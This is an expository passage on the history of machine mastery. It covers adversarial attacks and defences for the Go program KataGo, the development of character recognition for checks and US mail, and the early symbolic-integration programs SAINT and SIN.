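In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and learned by the self-play method that AlphaZero extended to chess two months later. One network replaced the earlier two, and its estimate replaced the playouts. The search chose better moves than the network could alone, so training the network to match those choices made the next search stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. After longer training, it beat a later version, which had defeated leading professionals online, by 89 games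 to 11.

### How a weak program beats KataGo

KataGo, released by the programmer David Wu in 2019, is the strongest downloadable Go program. It learned through a more efficient version of AlphaGo Zero's training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo. The new program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies instead of assuming that its opponent would play as it would.

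A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker first succeeded by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9% of these games. The team then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and started again.

The second attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The attack worked just as well when the team removed the ban on early passing:

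| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

A visit is one sample in the tree search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, it needs over an hour per move on a good home computer. The opponent's last win rate comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 57% and 84%, but KataGo was clearly still losing often.

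The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, and its training used less than 14% as much computation as KataGo's. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, learned its method from its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs, and people have since used its method to beat several others.

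Wu suggested an explanation in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a post about the attack. He thought the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. On a ring, the count could go all the way round and include the same liberties twice. This shortcut would give the right answer in more than 99.9% of positions, so training would do little to correct it. He was over 70% confident in this general account.

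### Attempts to defend KataGo

The KataGo project responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring on the board, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new network, it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, by training a new program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. The new program reached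 about the level of the best human players.

| Defence | Visits per move by the defender | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network, with a different attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training from ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same network, with a different attacker | 512 | 81% |
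| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helped in some cases. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the attacker that won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits won only 27% at 65,536. The one that won 81% at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096.

Nearly all the new attacks again involved a ring, with a different shape or different stones inside it. These changes make little difference to a person, but each was enough to defeat a network trained on the earlier versions. The exception, which won 91% of its games, led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, as if it could capture one back. The rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier position.

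Defending against a known attack takes much less computation than finding a new one. In the nine-round experiment, the attacking side used 18 times as much computation as the defending side. However, the last attacker had to find only one weakness, and it needed only 26% of the total computation that had gone into the defended network.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reported that a network combining the two designs cut the average chance of a successful ring attack from 70% to 24%. That test used the known attacker. The defences that Tseng and colleagues tested also did well against attackers they had already met, but the revised paper of January 2025 still reported no defence that stopped newly trained ones.

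### What mastery means in Go

In normal play, the best programs are much stronger than people. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul, but he received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. He lost the first game after his estimated chance of winning had passed 99%, then won the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. Before the match he had said a person could not win an even game, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026).

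Observers had expected Shin to do worse. KataGo was thought to be two or three stones stronger than the 2016 version of AlphaGo, as NOWnews' *人類的逆襲！圍棋世界第一申真諝2：1逆轉擊敗最強AI「KataGo」* (2026) reported, and some analysts had suggested that Shin might need a six-stone handicap. Three games are too few to establish the right handicap, and Shin told reporters that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

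Shin also noticed that KataGo did not take desperate risks when behind. Its search assumes a strong reply to every move, so it does not favor moves that work only if a person makes a mistake. Chinook's team had faced a similar problem in checkers and solved it by scoring some draws above others.

Shin won by taking territory and, in the second game, by cutting a large group in two, without needing a ring. But Pelrine had shown that a much weaker player who knows the trick can beat a program that Shin would not expect to beat on even terms. Elo ratings place every player on one scale, so they cannot describe a cycle in which the attacking program beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacking program.

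A program that plays better than any human in ordinary games can still lose to someone who is looking for its mistakes. Epstein's compromise, in which researchers accept expert play instead of perfect play, works best if the remaining mistakes are too subtle for people to exploit. KataGo had been in wide use for three years before anyone published a mistake of its that an amateur could exploit. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the result doesn't show that chess programs have similar weaknesses.

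No one has come close to proving the result of perfect play on the full board. Go has about 10¹⁷² positions. Even if a proof needed to examine only the square root of that number, as in the most favourable case for checkers, that would still be 10⁸⁶ positions.

### Whether Zobrist's program was a first step

Go programmers changed their main method twice. In 2006 random playouts replaced influence functions and hand-written rules about groups, and between 2015 and 2017 learned networks replaced the playouts. The tree search of 2006 survived the second change and is still part of KataGo, so Crazy Stone's early wins on the small board were a first step toward superhuman play. Zobrist's win over a beginner was not such a step, since his successors refined influence, groups and patterns for thirty years and their best program could still lose when given a 29-stone handicap.

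Two of Zobrist's ideas were more successful than his program. The first was to give each possible move a random code and combine the codes of all the moves played into a single number for the position. This number lets a program recognise a position it has already searched, and programmers of all kinds of games adopted the method. The second was to treat Go as a problem of recognising patterns in a picture. AlphaGo's networks were a type that researchers had developed for images, but they learned their patterns from millions of positions, and adjusting an influence formula could not have produced those patterns.

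Go's exact rules and clear winner eventually mattered because they let a program play any number of games by itself and determine with certainty who won each one. Both playouts and self-play training require this. Zobrist's program and its successors used the same rules mainly to generate legal moves.

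## Character recognition: from template matching to reading checks and mail

Unlike checkers, chess and Go, reading has no exact rules that define a right answer. Nobody can list every arrangement of ink that counts as a 4, and a smudged digit may have no certain answer. Mastery here therefore means that machines do the reading routinely and leave a small share to people. Machines could read clean type of a fixed design by the early 1950s. Handwriting took much longer, and the share of handwritten addresses in the US mail that machines could read was still under 2% in early 1997 before rising to about 98% by 2013.

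### Matching against templates

The simplest reading machines compared a scanned character with stored pictures, called templates, and chose the closest. Suppose the scanner divides each character into a grid of five cells by five, and the program counts the cells in which the character and the template agree. Here are templates for L and I, with an L that the printer has placed one column too far to the right:

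```
Template L     Template I     Shifted L
. # . . .      . . # . .      . . # . .
. # . . .      . . # . .      . . # . .
. # . . .      . . # . .      . . # . .
. # . . .      . . # . .      . . # . .
. # # # .      . . # . .      . . # # #
```

A perfect match scores 25.

| Scanned character | Score against L | Score against I | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L in the expected place | 25 | 15 | L |
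| The same L, one column to the right | 15 | 23 | I |
| L in a bolder font, with a stem two columns wide | 21 | 19 | L |

The shifted L has most of its ink where the I template has ink, so the program reads it as an I. In the bolder font the program still gives the right answer, but the margin shrinks from ten cells to two. If the printer also leaves the top two cells of the left column blank, the scores become 19 and 21, and the program reads the letter as an I again.

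A program can slide each template around to find the best fit, and it can store a separate set for each font. Both methods require more comparisons. If the program tries each template in its original position and shifted one cell in every direction, 26 letters need 234 comparisons per font for each character on the page.

Highleyman (1961) simulated a more refined version of template matching on an IBM 704. His templates were average characters, and the program scored an unknown character by its cross-correlation with each average, in essence the sum of the products of corresponding cells. He concluded that the method suited machine printing and perhaps constrained hand printing.

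### Fonts for machines and features chosen by people

Even typewriting was hard for machines to read. According to an early design study for a typewriting reader, in the collection of the US standards agency NIST, manufacturers built typewriters with little precision and the results were sometimes barely legible. One solution was to control what the machine had to read, for example by using stylized characters or a limited vocabulary. A survey of early reading machines, also from NIST, has a chapter on these "controlled solutions".

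Commercial readers of the mid-1950s read a single typeface. *Reader's Digest* used one to turn typed sales reports into punched cards. In the late 1950s American banks adopted a special set of ten digits and four symbols for the line of numbers at the bottom of a check. Banks print these characters in magnetic ink, and each one's odd shape produces a distinct signal as the check passes a reading head. Machines could then read the account number, but a clerk still had to read the amount, which the customer wrote by hand.

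Machines that read print improved steadily with this approach. According to Munson (1968), they had moved from one stylized font to many and still relied mainly on templates, while work on hand printing went more slowly. In the 1960s, the Post Office was testing a scanner for machine-printed addresses in Detroit. According to Time's *A Faster Sort of Mail*, it sorted mail 15 times faster than the best clerk, and the Postmaster General considered its arrival as important as that of the first American stamp.

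To read handwriting, researchers looked for measurements that stayed the same when a character's shape varied. In 1959 Bledsoe and Browning, in *Pattern Recognition and Reading by Machine*, described a system that compared pairs of photocells instead of whole pictures. Each cell was either light or dark, so a pair had four possible states (00, 01, 10 and 11). During training, the program recorded which states each pair had shown for each character. To read a new character, it counted, for each candidate, how many pairs were in a state recorded for that candidate. The program used 300 words of memory, four for each pair, so it had 75 pairs and the highest possible count was 75.

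The method coped with shifted letters because the program could learn a letter, such as I, in several positions. It read typewritten numbers without error in the cases tried, and the researchers went on to hand-blocked print and script. But the method is inherently limited because each new variation of a letter adds to the states recorded for it. Once most pairs have shown most states for most letters, the counts no longer distinguish one letter from another.

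In a 1960 article in *Scientific American*, Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser described a program that tested hand-printed capitals for features such as concave sides. It made only about 10% fewer correct identifications than human readers, but it had to distinguish just ten letters. A programmer also had to supply the features, the same limitation Samuel had met with his checkers program.

Results on more varied material were much worse. Highleyman had assembled a set of hand-printed characters that other researchers used for comparison. *Experiments with Highleyman's Data* (Munson, Duda and Hart, 1968) reported that general statistical methods misread 42% to 60% of these characters, and that detecting edges first reduced the error to 32%. The paper also estimated how many of the characters people would misread and proposed that figure as the standard, since a program can't be expected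 to read illegible characters.

IBM got better results by restricting how people wrote. The machine it showed at the 1964 World's Fair read handwritten digits with 92% accuracy for untrained people who followed its writing rules, according to *This Date in History*, a teaching page on the exhibit. If that figure is per digit, the machine would read a five-digit U.S. ZIP code correctly only about 66% of the time (0.92⁵).

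### Networks that learned their own features

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T's Bell Labs trained a neural network on digits from handwritten ZIP codes on real envelopes. The network took in the pixels of each digit and produced a score for each of the ten possible answers. Training used backpropagation to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusted every weight slightly to reduce the error. The group trained the network on 7,291 digits, which took three days. In 2022 a laptop repeated the run in about 90 seconds. The group tested the network on 2,007 other digits.

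The network misread 5% of the test digits. When the team let it reject the doubtful ones, about 12% of the digits, it misread only 1% of the rest.

LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, explained how this method differed from earlier ones. Earlier systems usually had a feature extractor, mostly designed by hand, that reduced the image to a short list of measurements, and a trainable classifier that chose the character from that list. Accuracy depended largely on how good the designer's features were, and designers had to start again for each new problem. The new networks learned the features and the classification together, from pixels.

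The designers still built in some knowledge about images, through weight sharing. The first layer of LeNet-5, the best known of these networks, takes an image of 32 by 32 pixels. Each unit looks at a patch of five by five pixels and computes a weighted sum of their values. Units that look at different patches form a grid, called a feature map, and all the units in one map use the same weights. The map therefore shows where in the image a particular small pattern, such as a vertical edge, occurs.

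A 5 × 5 patch fits into 28 × 28 positions, so each map has 784 units. All the units in a map share the same 25 weights and one constant. With six maps, the layer has 784 × 26 × 6 = 122,304 connections but only 26 × 6 = 156 adjustable numbers. Because it has fewer numbers to adjust, the network needs fewer training examples. The version for checks had 401,000 connections in all and about 90,000 adjustable numbers.

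Weight sharing also handles the shift that made the 25-cell template fail. If an L moves one pixel to the right, the same weights detect its edges in the new position, and the responses in the feature map also move one pixel to the right. The next layer shrinks each map from 28 by 28 to 14 by 14, so small movements matter less. Further layers combine edges into larger shapes.

Computing a feature map is a form of template matching. The network slides a small template over the image and calculates a score at each position, much as Highleyman did with whole letters. But the network learns its templates through training instead of having a designer choose them, and its later layers use combinations of matches to identify the character.

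### A check reader that compared segmentations

Recognizing single digits was not enough to read an amount, because people write digits that touch or break apart. A program has to decide where one character ends and the next begins before it can recognize either, but it often can't tell where to cut until it has recognized them. The right half of a 4 can look like a 1, and the right half of an 8 like a 3.

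*Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, by Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, describes a system that postponed deciding where one character ended and the next began. It first cut the writing into small pieces of ink and listed every way to group neighboring pieces into characters. LeNet-5 then gave each group a penalty, low if it looked like a good character and high if it did not. The system added up the penalties for each grouping and chose the one with the lowest total.

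Suppose a customer writes 24 with a gap in the 4, so that the system finds three pieces of ink: the 2, the left part of the 4, and its upright stroke. The penalties in this example are invented.

| Grouping | Best reading | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece 1; pieces 2 and 3 | 2, 4 | 0.2 + 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Each piece separately | 2, 6, 1 | 0.2 + 2.4 + 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Pieces 1 and 2; piece 3 | 8, 1 | 3.6 + 0.9 | 4.5 |
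| All three together | 8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The system reads 24. It can also calculate how far ahead this reading is by dividing its e^(−penalty) by the sum of e^(−penalty) over all readings. With only these four readings, the result is 0.607 / 0.655, or about 0.93. The machine handles this check if the bank accepts readings above 0.9, but a person does if the bank requires 0.95. A bank can therefore reduce errors by raising the threshold, but its staff will have to read more checks.

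The full system began with an image of the whole check and listed several areas that might contain the amount. For each group of ink, the network assigned penalties to 95 printable characters and to a "junk" class for anything that was not a character. A grammar then removed every string that could not be a sum of money. This helped most with business checks, where the amount is usually printed clearly but may appear almost anywhere, whereas on personal checks it is easy to find but hard to read.

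The network first learned from 500,000 images of single characters, along with distorted copies. The team then trained the whole system on complete checks, each labeled only with its correct amount. This lowered the penalty on readings that gave the right amount relative to the penalties on readings that gave any other valid amount. Nobody had to mark where each character began, a task LeCun and colleagues describe as slow, costly and hard to do consistently.

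On a mixture of business and personal checks, the system read 50% correctly, misread 1% and rejected the other 49%, leaving them for clerks to read. Le Cun and colleagues considered this good enough to pay for itself.

A bank began using the system in June 1996, as part of a line of check-reading machines from the manufacturer NCR. It was soon reading millions of checks a month, the figure given in the 1998 paper's introduction, although the abstract gives several million a day.

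### How the Postal Service read handwritten addresses

The United States Postal Service had a similar problem on a much larger scale. Its first large group of address-reading machines, in the early 1980s, could read some handwritten digits, but the Postal Service rarely used that ability because of the errors. Letters the machines could not read had to be sorted by hand, at 500 to 1,000 pieces an hour instead of 30,000.

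Later the Postal Service sent pictures of unread addresses to remote encoding centers, where workers called keyers typed in enough of each address to produce a bar code. It added a second, more powerful reading machine, the Remote Computer Reader, to try these addresses before they reached the keyers. The new machine read 36.2% of the printed addresses that the first could not read, but only 1.8% of handwritten mail, according to Srihari and Kuebert in *Integration of Hand-Written Address Interpretation Technology into the United States Postal Service*. Sargur Srihari directed a research center at the State University of New York at Buffalo, which the Postal Service had funded since 1984 to work on handwriting.

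The Buffalo software benefited from a fact about mail that does not depend on handwriting. An address contains the same information more than once, and the Postal Service has a list of all the valid answers. The software worked in this order:

1. It separated the address into lines, and the lines into words, keeping up to four guesses about where the gaps fell.
2. It worked out which words were the ZIP code, the city, the street number and the street name.
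3. It read the digits of the ZIP code and the street number.
4. It looked up that ZIP code and street number in a directory of 140 million delivery points, which returned the names of the streets where that number exists.
5. It compared the handwritten street name with the names on that short list.

The last two steps matter most. A program that reads single letters correctly 80% of the time will get every letter of a six-letter name right only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). But if the directory lists ten street names, the program only has to choose the one that best fits the whole word, which it can do even when several letters are unreadable. The list also helps catch misread ZIP codes, because when the ZIP code is wrong, often none of the listed names will fit the writing.

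In 1968 Munson wrote that researchers had paid little attention to context, apart from a brief discussion by Bledsoe and Browning. In postal reading, context turned a digit recognizer into a useful machine. This worked because a committee of postal planners had created ZIP codes in 1963 and the Postal Service maintained the directory, whereas no such list exists for letters in ordinary prose.

To decide whether to accept a street name, the software first used a fast word recognizer that compared the handwriting with every name on the list. When its confidence was neither very high nor very low, the software also ran a slower recognizer that worked letter by letter, and accepted the name if the two agreed. Unlike LeNet-5, the software had about 500 modules and 200,000 lines of code, and its digit recognizers relied largely on features designed by people.

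In September 1996 the Postal Service tested the software on live mail in Tampa, Florida. It fully coded 15.8% of 1,290,147 handwritten letters, with errors in fewer than 1% of the five-digit ZIP codes and fewer than 2% of the extra digits that identify the delivery point. Adding another recognizer and a second attempt at failed images raised the rate to 23% but halved the program's speed. Speed mattered because mail must leave the building by a certain time. Even the initial software would have slowed the machine from about 120,000 images an hour to 70,000, so the Postal Service bought extra processors.

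Even a machine that read only 16% of its input made economic sense. O'Hara (1997) reported that keying cost $25 per 1,000 letters and that the Postal Service received 40 million handwritten pieces a day. At that price and volume, raising the read rate from 2% to 25% would save about $230,000 a day in keying. An upgrade costing $10 million, roughly the minimum O'Hara expected, would pay for itself in about six weeks.

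That calculation depends on the machine being able to reject mail it can't read. If it had been forced to guess every address, it would have sent most handwritten mail to the wrong place. Bar-Hillel had set the same condition for translation.

### Read rates from 1997 to 2024

Progress after Tampa was quick. According to USPS's *Turning Research and Development into Reality*, an early version of the software read one in eight handwritten pieces, and an improved version, installed at all 251 large plants by October 1997, read one in four. Srihari and Kuebert still called handwriting recognition a field in its infancy, and the software could not yet read most handwritten mail. Less than two years later the machines read 53%, according to McAllister's *Computing Handwritten Envelopes* (1999). Mayer's *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* gave the same figure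 and reported that the next contract paid the supplier extra for read rates above 75% and for fewer errors.

An undated notice in Tech Monitor gives 86% for a later stage. *Where mail with illegible addresses goes to be read* (Hot Air, 2013), which reprints a newspaper report, gives nearly 98% for hand-addressed mail and 99.5% for machine-addressed mail. *Reading the Handwriting on the Letter* (Govindaraju, 2016) gives 2014 figures of 98% for hand-addressed mail and over 99% for all letters.

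USPS (2015) reported that machines could sort 99% of letters, counting printed and handwritten mail together. USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* stated in 2024 that about 99% of printed and handwritten addresses were readable, compared with fewer than half in the 1990s.

| Date | Handwritten addresses read | All mail, printed and handwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1997 | Under 2% | |
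| Late 1997 | About 25% | |
| Spring 1999 | 53% | |
| Later, undated | 86% | |
| 2013 | Nearly 98% | |
| 2014 | 98% | Over 99% of letters |
| 2015 | | 99% of letters |
| 2024 | | About 99% of addresses |

The 99% figure for 2024 combines printed and handwritten addresses, so it does not show a further improvement on 98%. Printed addresses are easier to read and far more common, so they largely determine the combined rate. Suppose one letter in ten is handwritten, and machines read 99.5% of printed addresses and 98% of handwritten ones. The combined rate is then 99.35%. If machines read only 95% of the handwritten addresses, it would still be 99.05%. The figures for 2015 and 2024 therefore cannot show whether machines have become better at reading handwriting since 2014.

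The sources also measure slightly different things. The early figures count letters that a machine coded down to the delivery point, while "read" in the 2013 report may mean something looser. Postal Times' *When the USPS can't decipher bad handwriting* repeats a television report that about 75,000 of the three million letters passing through the Salt Lake City plant each day, or 2.5%, went to keyers, a higher share than the national average.

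Even with these uncertainties, progress in the handwritten series clearly slowed. The first 51 points, from 2% to 53%, took a little over two years, and the next 45 took about fourteen. Bar-Hillel had described the same pattern in translation, but the Postal Service could benefit without reaching 100%, because each additional point was worth money and people handled the rest.

### The addresses that people still read

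In 1997 about 32,000 people in 55 encoding centers keyed addresses for 19 billion letters. USPS's *2001 Comprehensive Statement on Postal Operations* reported that better recognition had allowed the agency to close 30 centers between September 1999 and the end of 2001. Only the Salt Lake City center has remained since 2013, although managers had set the centers up as a temporary measure.

The remaining center also receives fewer pictures than it used to. The Postal Record (2022), a letter carriers' magazine, gave an average of 4.7 million a day for 2021 and 3 million for 2022. By 2024 it was 2.3 million, and more than 730 people worked there. Better machines explain only part of the decline. Americans also send far fewer handwritten letters, so closures and falling staff numbers overstate how much the software improved.

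In 2016, The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* reported that the center's keyers also handled packages, large envelopes and change-of-address forms, and that machines read 99% of letters but only about 80% of packages. A parcel's label can be on any side, at any angle or under tape, and a machine has to find it before reading it.

Keyers and machines also share the reading of individual addresses. When the machine can read only part of an address, it sends the keyer that part with the picture, and the keyer types the rest. At the pace The Postal Record reports, a keyer has about four seconds for each picture.

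As the machines improved, the mail left to the keyers became harder. The center's manager, Barbara Batin, said in 2013 that it used to receive fairly legible letters that the machines couldn't read, but now received the worst handwriting imaginable. Other addresses are hard for reasons besides legibility. Some people put the lines in the wrong order, or let a printed address run over so that half of the ZIP code lands on the next line. A child may write only "Grandma". One envelope had a ZIP code and a description of a yellow house near a gas station, and the keyer sent it to the local post office, hoping someone there knew the house.

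To read such mail, the machine needs knowledge of the world or of the people involved, and sometimes the information is missing. Keyers cannot solve all of it either. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Have Bad Handwriting?* (2015), they do not guess. The system checks what they type against the postal database, and mail that still has no match goes to another office, where staff open it and look for clues.

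A postal service can also remove difficult cases by changing what people write. According to Batin, Canada Post looked at the American system but chose to require customers to print their addresses instead. The banks had done much the same with their magnetic digits.

### Old handwriting and complicated pages

Outside mail and banking, character recognition systems often have no directory, grammar or form to rely on. An eighteenth-century letter may contain obsolete spellings, faded ink, abbreviations and names that appear in no list. Systems that read such material now often use large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to predict likely words and can also take images as input. These models provide the kind of context that the postal system got from its directory, but the words they predict are not guaranteed to be valid.

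In late 2024, the historian Mark Humphries and his colleagues reported testing several large language models on English handwriting from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The models got between 5.7% and 7% of the characters wrong, fewer than specialized transcription software did. When a model corrected a first transcription, the error fell to as little as 3.5% of words and 1.8% of characters (36 mistakes on a page of 2,000 characters). Newer models have probably reduced these rates, at least for English, which is much better represented in their training data than most languages.

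A misread character in an archive also tends to be harder to notice than one on a check. When a model fills a gap with a plausible word, the text reads smoothly, and a reader won't find the mistake without comparing the text with the page. Bar-Hillel objected to 95% accurate translations for this reason.

On a complicated modern page, a program may recognize every character and still read straight across two columns, attach a number to the wrong row of a table or lose part of a formula. In October 2025 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle reported that its reader olmOCR 2 passed about 82% of some 7,000 tests on English-language PDF pages. Each test checks one detail, such as whether a particular sentence appears, two passages are in the right order or a table cell has the right neighbor. The tests deliberately include difficult pages, so the score does not mean that the program misreads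 18% of an ordinary document.

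## Symbolic integration: from a student-level program to a decision procedure

Integrating a function means finding an antiderivative, another function whose derivative is the original one. For example, an antiderivative of 2x is x², because the derivative of x² is 2x. Differentiation follows fixed rules that cover every formula, so anyone can check an answer exactly by differentiating it. Integration has no such set of rules, so students learn a collection of methods and guess which one will work.

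An elementary function is one built from constants, the variable, arithmetic, roots, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions. Some elementary functions have no elementary antiderivative, so a complete method must find an elementary antiderivative when one exists and prove that none exists otherwise. The first successful program could find antiderivatives but could not prove that none existed.

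### Slagle's SAINT

James Slagle wrote SAINT (Symbolic Automatic INTegrator) for his doctorate at MIT in 1961. Like the Logic Theorist, it worked backward from the problem, replacing the given integral with others whose solutions would provide the answer.

*The Spirit Of The Undertaking*, a set of MIT lecture slides, lists the program's integration methods. The program could look up the antiderivatives of 26 standard forms, such as 1/x. It also had eight transformations that are almost always right, such as splitting the integral of a sum into separate integrals, and ten heuristic transformations, mostly substitutions, which often help but may not lead to a solution.

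SAINT first tried the standard forms and the eight safe transformations. If these did not solve the integral, it added the integral to a list of open subgoals and ranked it by depth, the number of operations nested inside one another. For example, x·e^(x²) has a depth of 3, because x² has a depth of 1, e^(x²) has a depth of 2, and the product adds one more. SAINT then took one of the simplest open subgoals and applied the heuristic transformations that fitted it, which produced further subgoals. If it tried several substitutions, only one had to succeed, but when it split a sum, it had to integrate every part.

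The best-known example is the integral of x⁴/(1 − x²)^(5/2).

1. SAINT found no standard form or safe transformation that applied, so it substituted y = arcsin x. Then x = sin y, 1 − x² = cos² y and dx = cos y dy, and the integral became ∫ sin⁴y / cos⁴y dy.
2. It found three ways to continue. It could rewrite the integrand as tan⁴y, rewrite it as 1/cot⁴y, or substitute z = tan(y/2), which gives 32z⁴ / ((1 + z²)(1 − z²)⁴).
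3. It took a wrong turn with the second form. Substituting z = cot y gives −1/(z⁴(1 + z²)). A student would split this into partial fractions, a sum of simpler fractions, but SAINT had no method for that.
4. The first form worked. Substituting z = tan y gives z⁴/(1 + z²), which is z² − 1 + 1/(1 + z²) after division.
5. SAINT integrated the three terms separately. The first two give z³/3 − z. For the last, it substituted w = arctan z, which left ∫ dw = w.
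6. Undoing the substitutions gave arcsin x − tan(arcsin x) + ⅓ tan³(arcsin x).

A textbook would write the tan(arcsin x) in the answer as x/√(1 − x²). *Symbolic Integration* (Moses, 1967), a later MIT thesis that used SAINT as its point of comparison, reports that SAINT took 11 minutes and created 13 subgoals.

Slagle gave SAINT 86 problems. It solved all 32 that he supplied himself and 52 of 54 from MIT's freshman calculus examinations, taking about two minutes on each examination problem. However, he had left out examination problems that needed partial fractions, so the 54 did not cover the whole course. One of the two failures was the integral of cos √x, which becomes the integral of 2y cos y with the substitution y = √x and then needs integration by parts.

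SAINT's search trees were very small. The 84 solved problems needed an average of 5.3 subgoals, of which 1.25 did not contribute to the answer. The solutions were about three steps deep, with fewer than one heuristic step on average. Search was feasible for SAINT because freshman integrals need so little of it. Slagle compared the program to a good freshman, but Joel Moses, who wrote the 1967 thesis, did not think that level was good enough for practical use.

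### SIN and knowing which method fits

Moses wanted a program that worked like an expert, who usually sees at once what to do. His program, SIN (Symbolic INtegrator), had three stages, each more laborious than the one before.

The first stage used one method, derivative-divides, which had also been SAINT's most successful heuristic. It looks for an expression inside the integrand whose derivative also appears as a factor. In x·e^(x²), the inner expression is x² and its derivative is 2x. Dividing the integrand by 2x·e^(x²) leaves the constant ½, so the answer is ½e^(x²). This stage alone solved 45 of SAINT's 86 problems, in an average of 0.6 seconds.

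If the first stage failed, a routine called FORM looked for clues to which of eleven specialized methods might apply. When it found sin x, for example, it called the method for trigonometric functions, which first checked whether it could make progress. That method could not make progress with eˣ sin x, so it reported failure and FORM could try another. Only two of the 86 problems reached the third stage, which contained general methods such as integration by parts.

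To integrate (x² + x)/√x, SAINT would consider rearranging the quadratic in the numerator, which does not help. SIN would detect the square root and substitute y = √x, which turns the integrand into 2y⁴ + 2y², a polynomial that is easy to integrate. SIN could also commit to a method sooner because it had stronger tools for finishing the problem, including a program that other researchers had written in 1964 to integrate rational functions, which are fractions of polynomials. SAINT's unhelpful substitution led to a rational function, which SIN could have integrated.

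SIN solved all 86 problems, averaging 2.4 seconds each and taking less than one second on most, whereas SAINT had averaged 2.4 minutes. Most of this gain came from faster execution rather than knowledge of integration. SIN ran on a somewhat faster computer, and Moses had compiled it into machine instructions in advance, while most of SAINT was translated as it ran. Running SIN the same way slowed it by a factor of 15 on the problems he tried. He estimated that under equal conditions SIN would be only about three times as fast as SAINT, because both programs spent most of their time on algebra, such as simplifying expressions. On the worked example, SIN needed two subgoals instead of 13 but still took nearly nine seconds.

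The knowledge mattered more for harder problems. Harold McIntosh, a physicist, had solved eleven integrals for a paper with the help of a printed table, and he asked Moses to try them. SIN could not do them at first. Moses rewrote one method and added another to get the answers in the form McIntosh wanted. SIN then solved all eleven and exposed minor errors in McIntosh's answers. This test was closer than Slagle's examination to the comparison with professionals that Dreyfus had asked for, but it is weak evidence of how SIN would do on new questions, because Moses had added methods for these ones.

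Moses presented SIN as an argument about AI research as a whole. He thought the field had drifted toward general problem-solving mechanisms that worked on toy problems. He complained that one researcher seemed to consider it "cheating" to give a program much knowledge of its subject.

### Liouville's theorem

SIN's third stage also contained a method called Edge, short for "educated guess". It guessed the form of the antiderivative with unknown coefficients, then solved for them. This kind of guess works for (1 + 2x²)e^(x²), one of Moses's examples of what SIN could integrate. If the antiderivative has the form (ax + b)e^(x²), its derivative is (a + 2bx + 2ax²)e^(x²). This matches the integrand when a = 1 and b = 0, giving x·e^(x²).

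Guessing the form is not as risky as it sounds, because of a theorem that the French mathematician Joseph Liouville proved in the 1830s. Take an elementary function f and consider every function that can be made from x and the exponentials, logarithms and roots in f by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Liouville's theorem states that if f has any elementary antiderivative, it has one of the form

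∫ f dx = v + c₁ log u₁ + … + cₘ log uₘ

where v and each u belong to that collection and each c is a constant. (New constants, such as √2 or √−1, may be needed.) Trigonometric functions are covered because they can be written as exponentials with √−1 in the exponent.

The antiderivative contains no exponentials or roots that were not already in the problem, and any new logarithms appear only as added terms with constant coefficients. Differentiation would not remove any other new exponentials, roots or logarithms. For example, the derivative of e^u still contains e^u, and the derivative of (log u)² still contains log u. A logarithm disappears only when it is multiplied by a constant, since the derivative of c log u is cu′/u.

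The theorem makes it possible to prove that e^(x²) has no elementary antiderivative.

1. Suppose it has one. Then v and the u's are made from x and e^(x²). The derivative of a(x)·e^(kx²) is again a multiple of e^(kx²), so different powers of e^(x²) cannot produce one another. The logarithms don't help, because u′/u either has e^(x²) in a denominator that nothing else can cancel or contains no e^(x²) at all. So the antiderivative must be a(x)·e^(x²) for some rational function a.
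2. Its derivative is (a′ + 2xa)e^(x²), which must equal e^(x²). So a′ + 2xa = 1.
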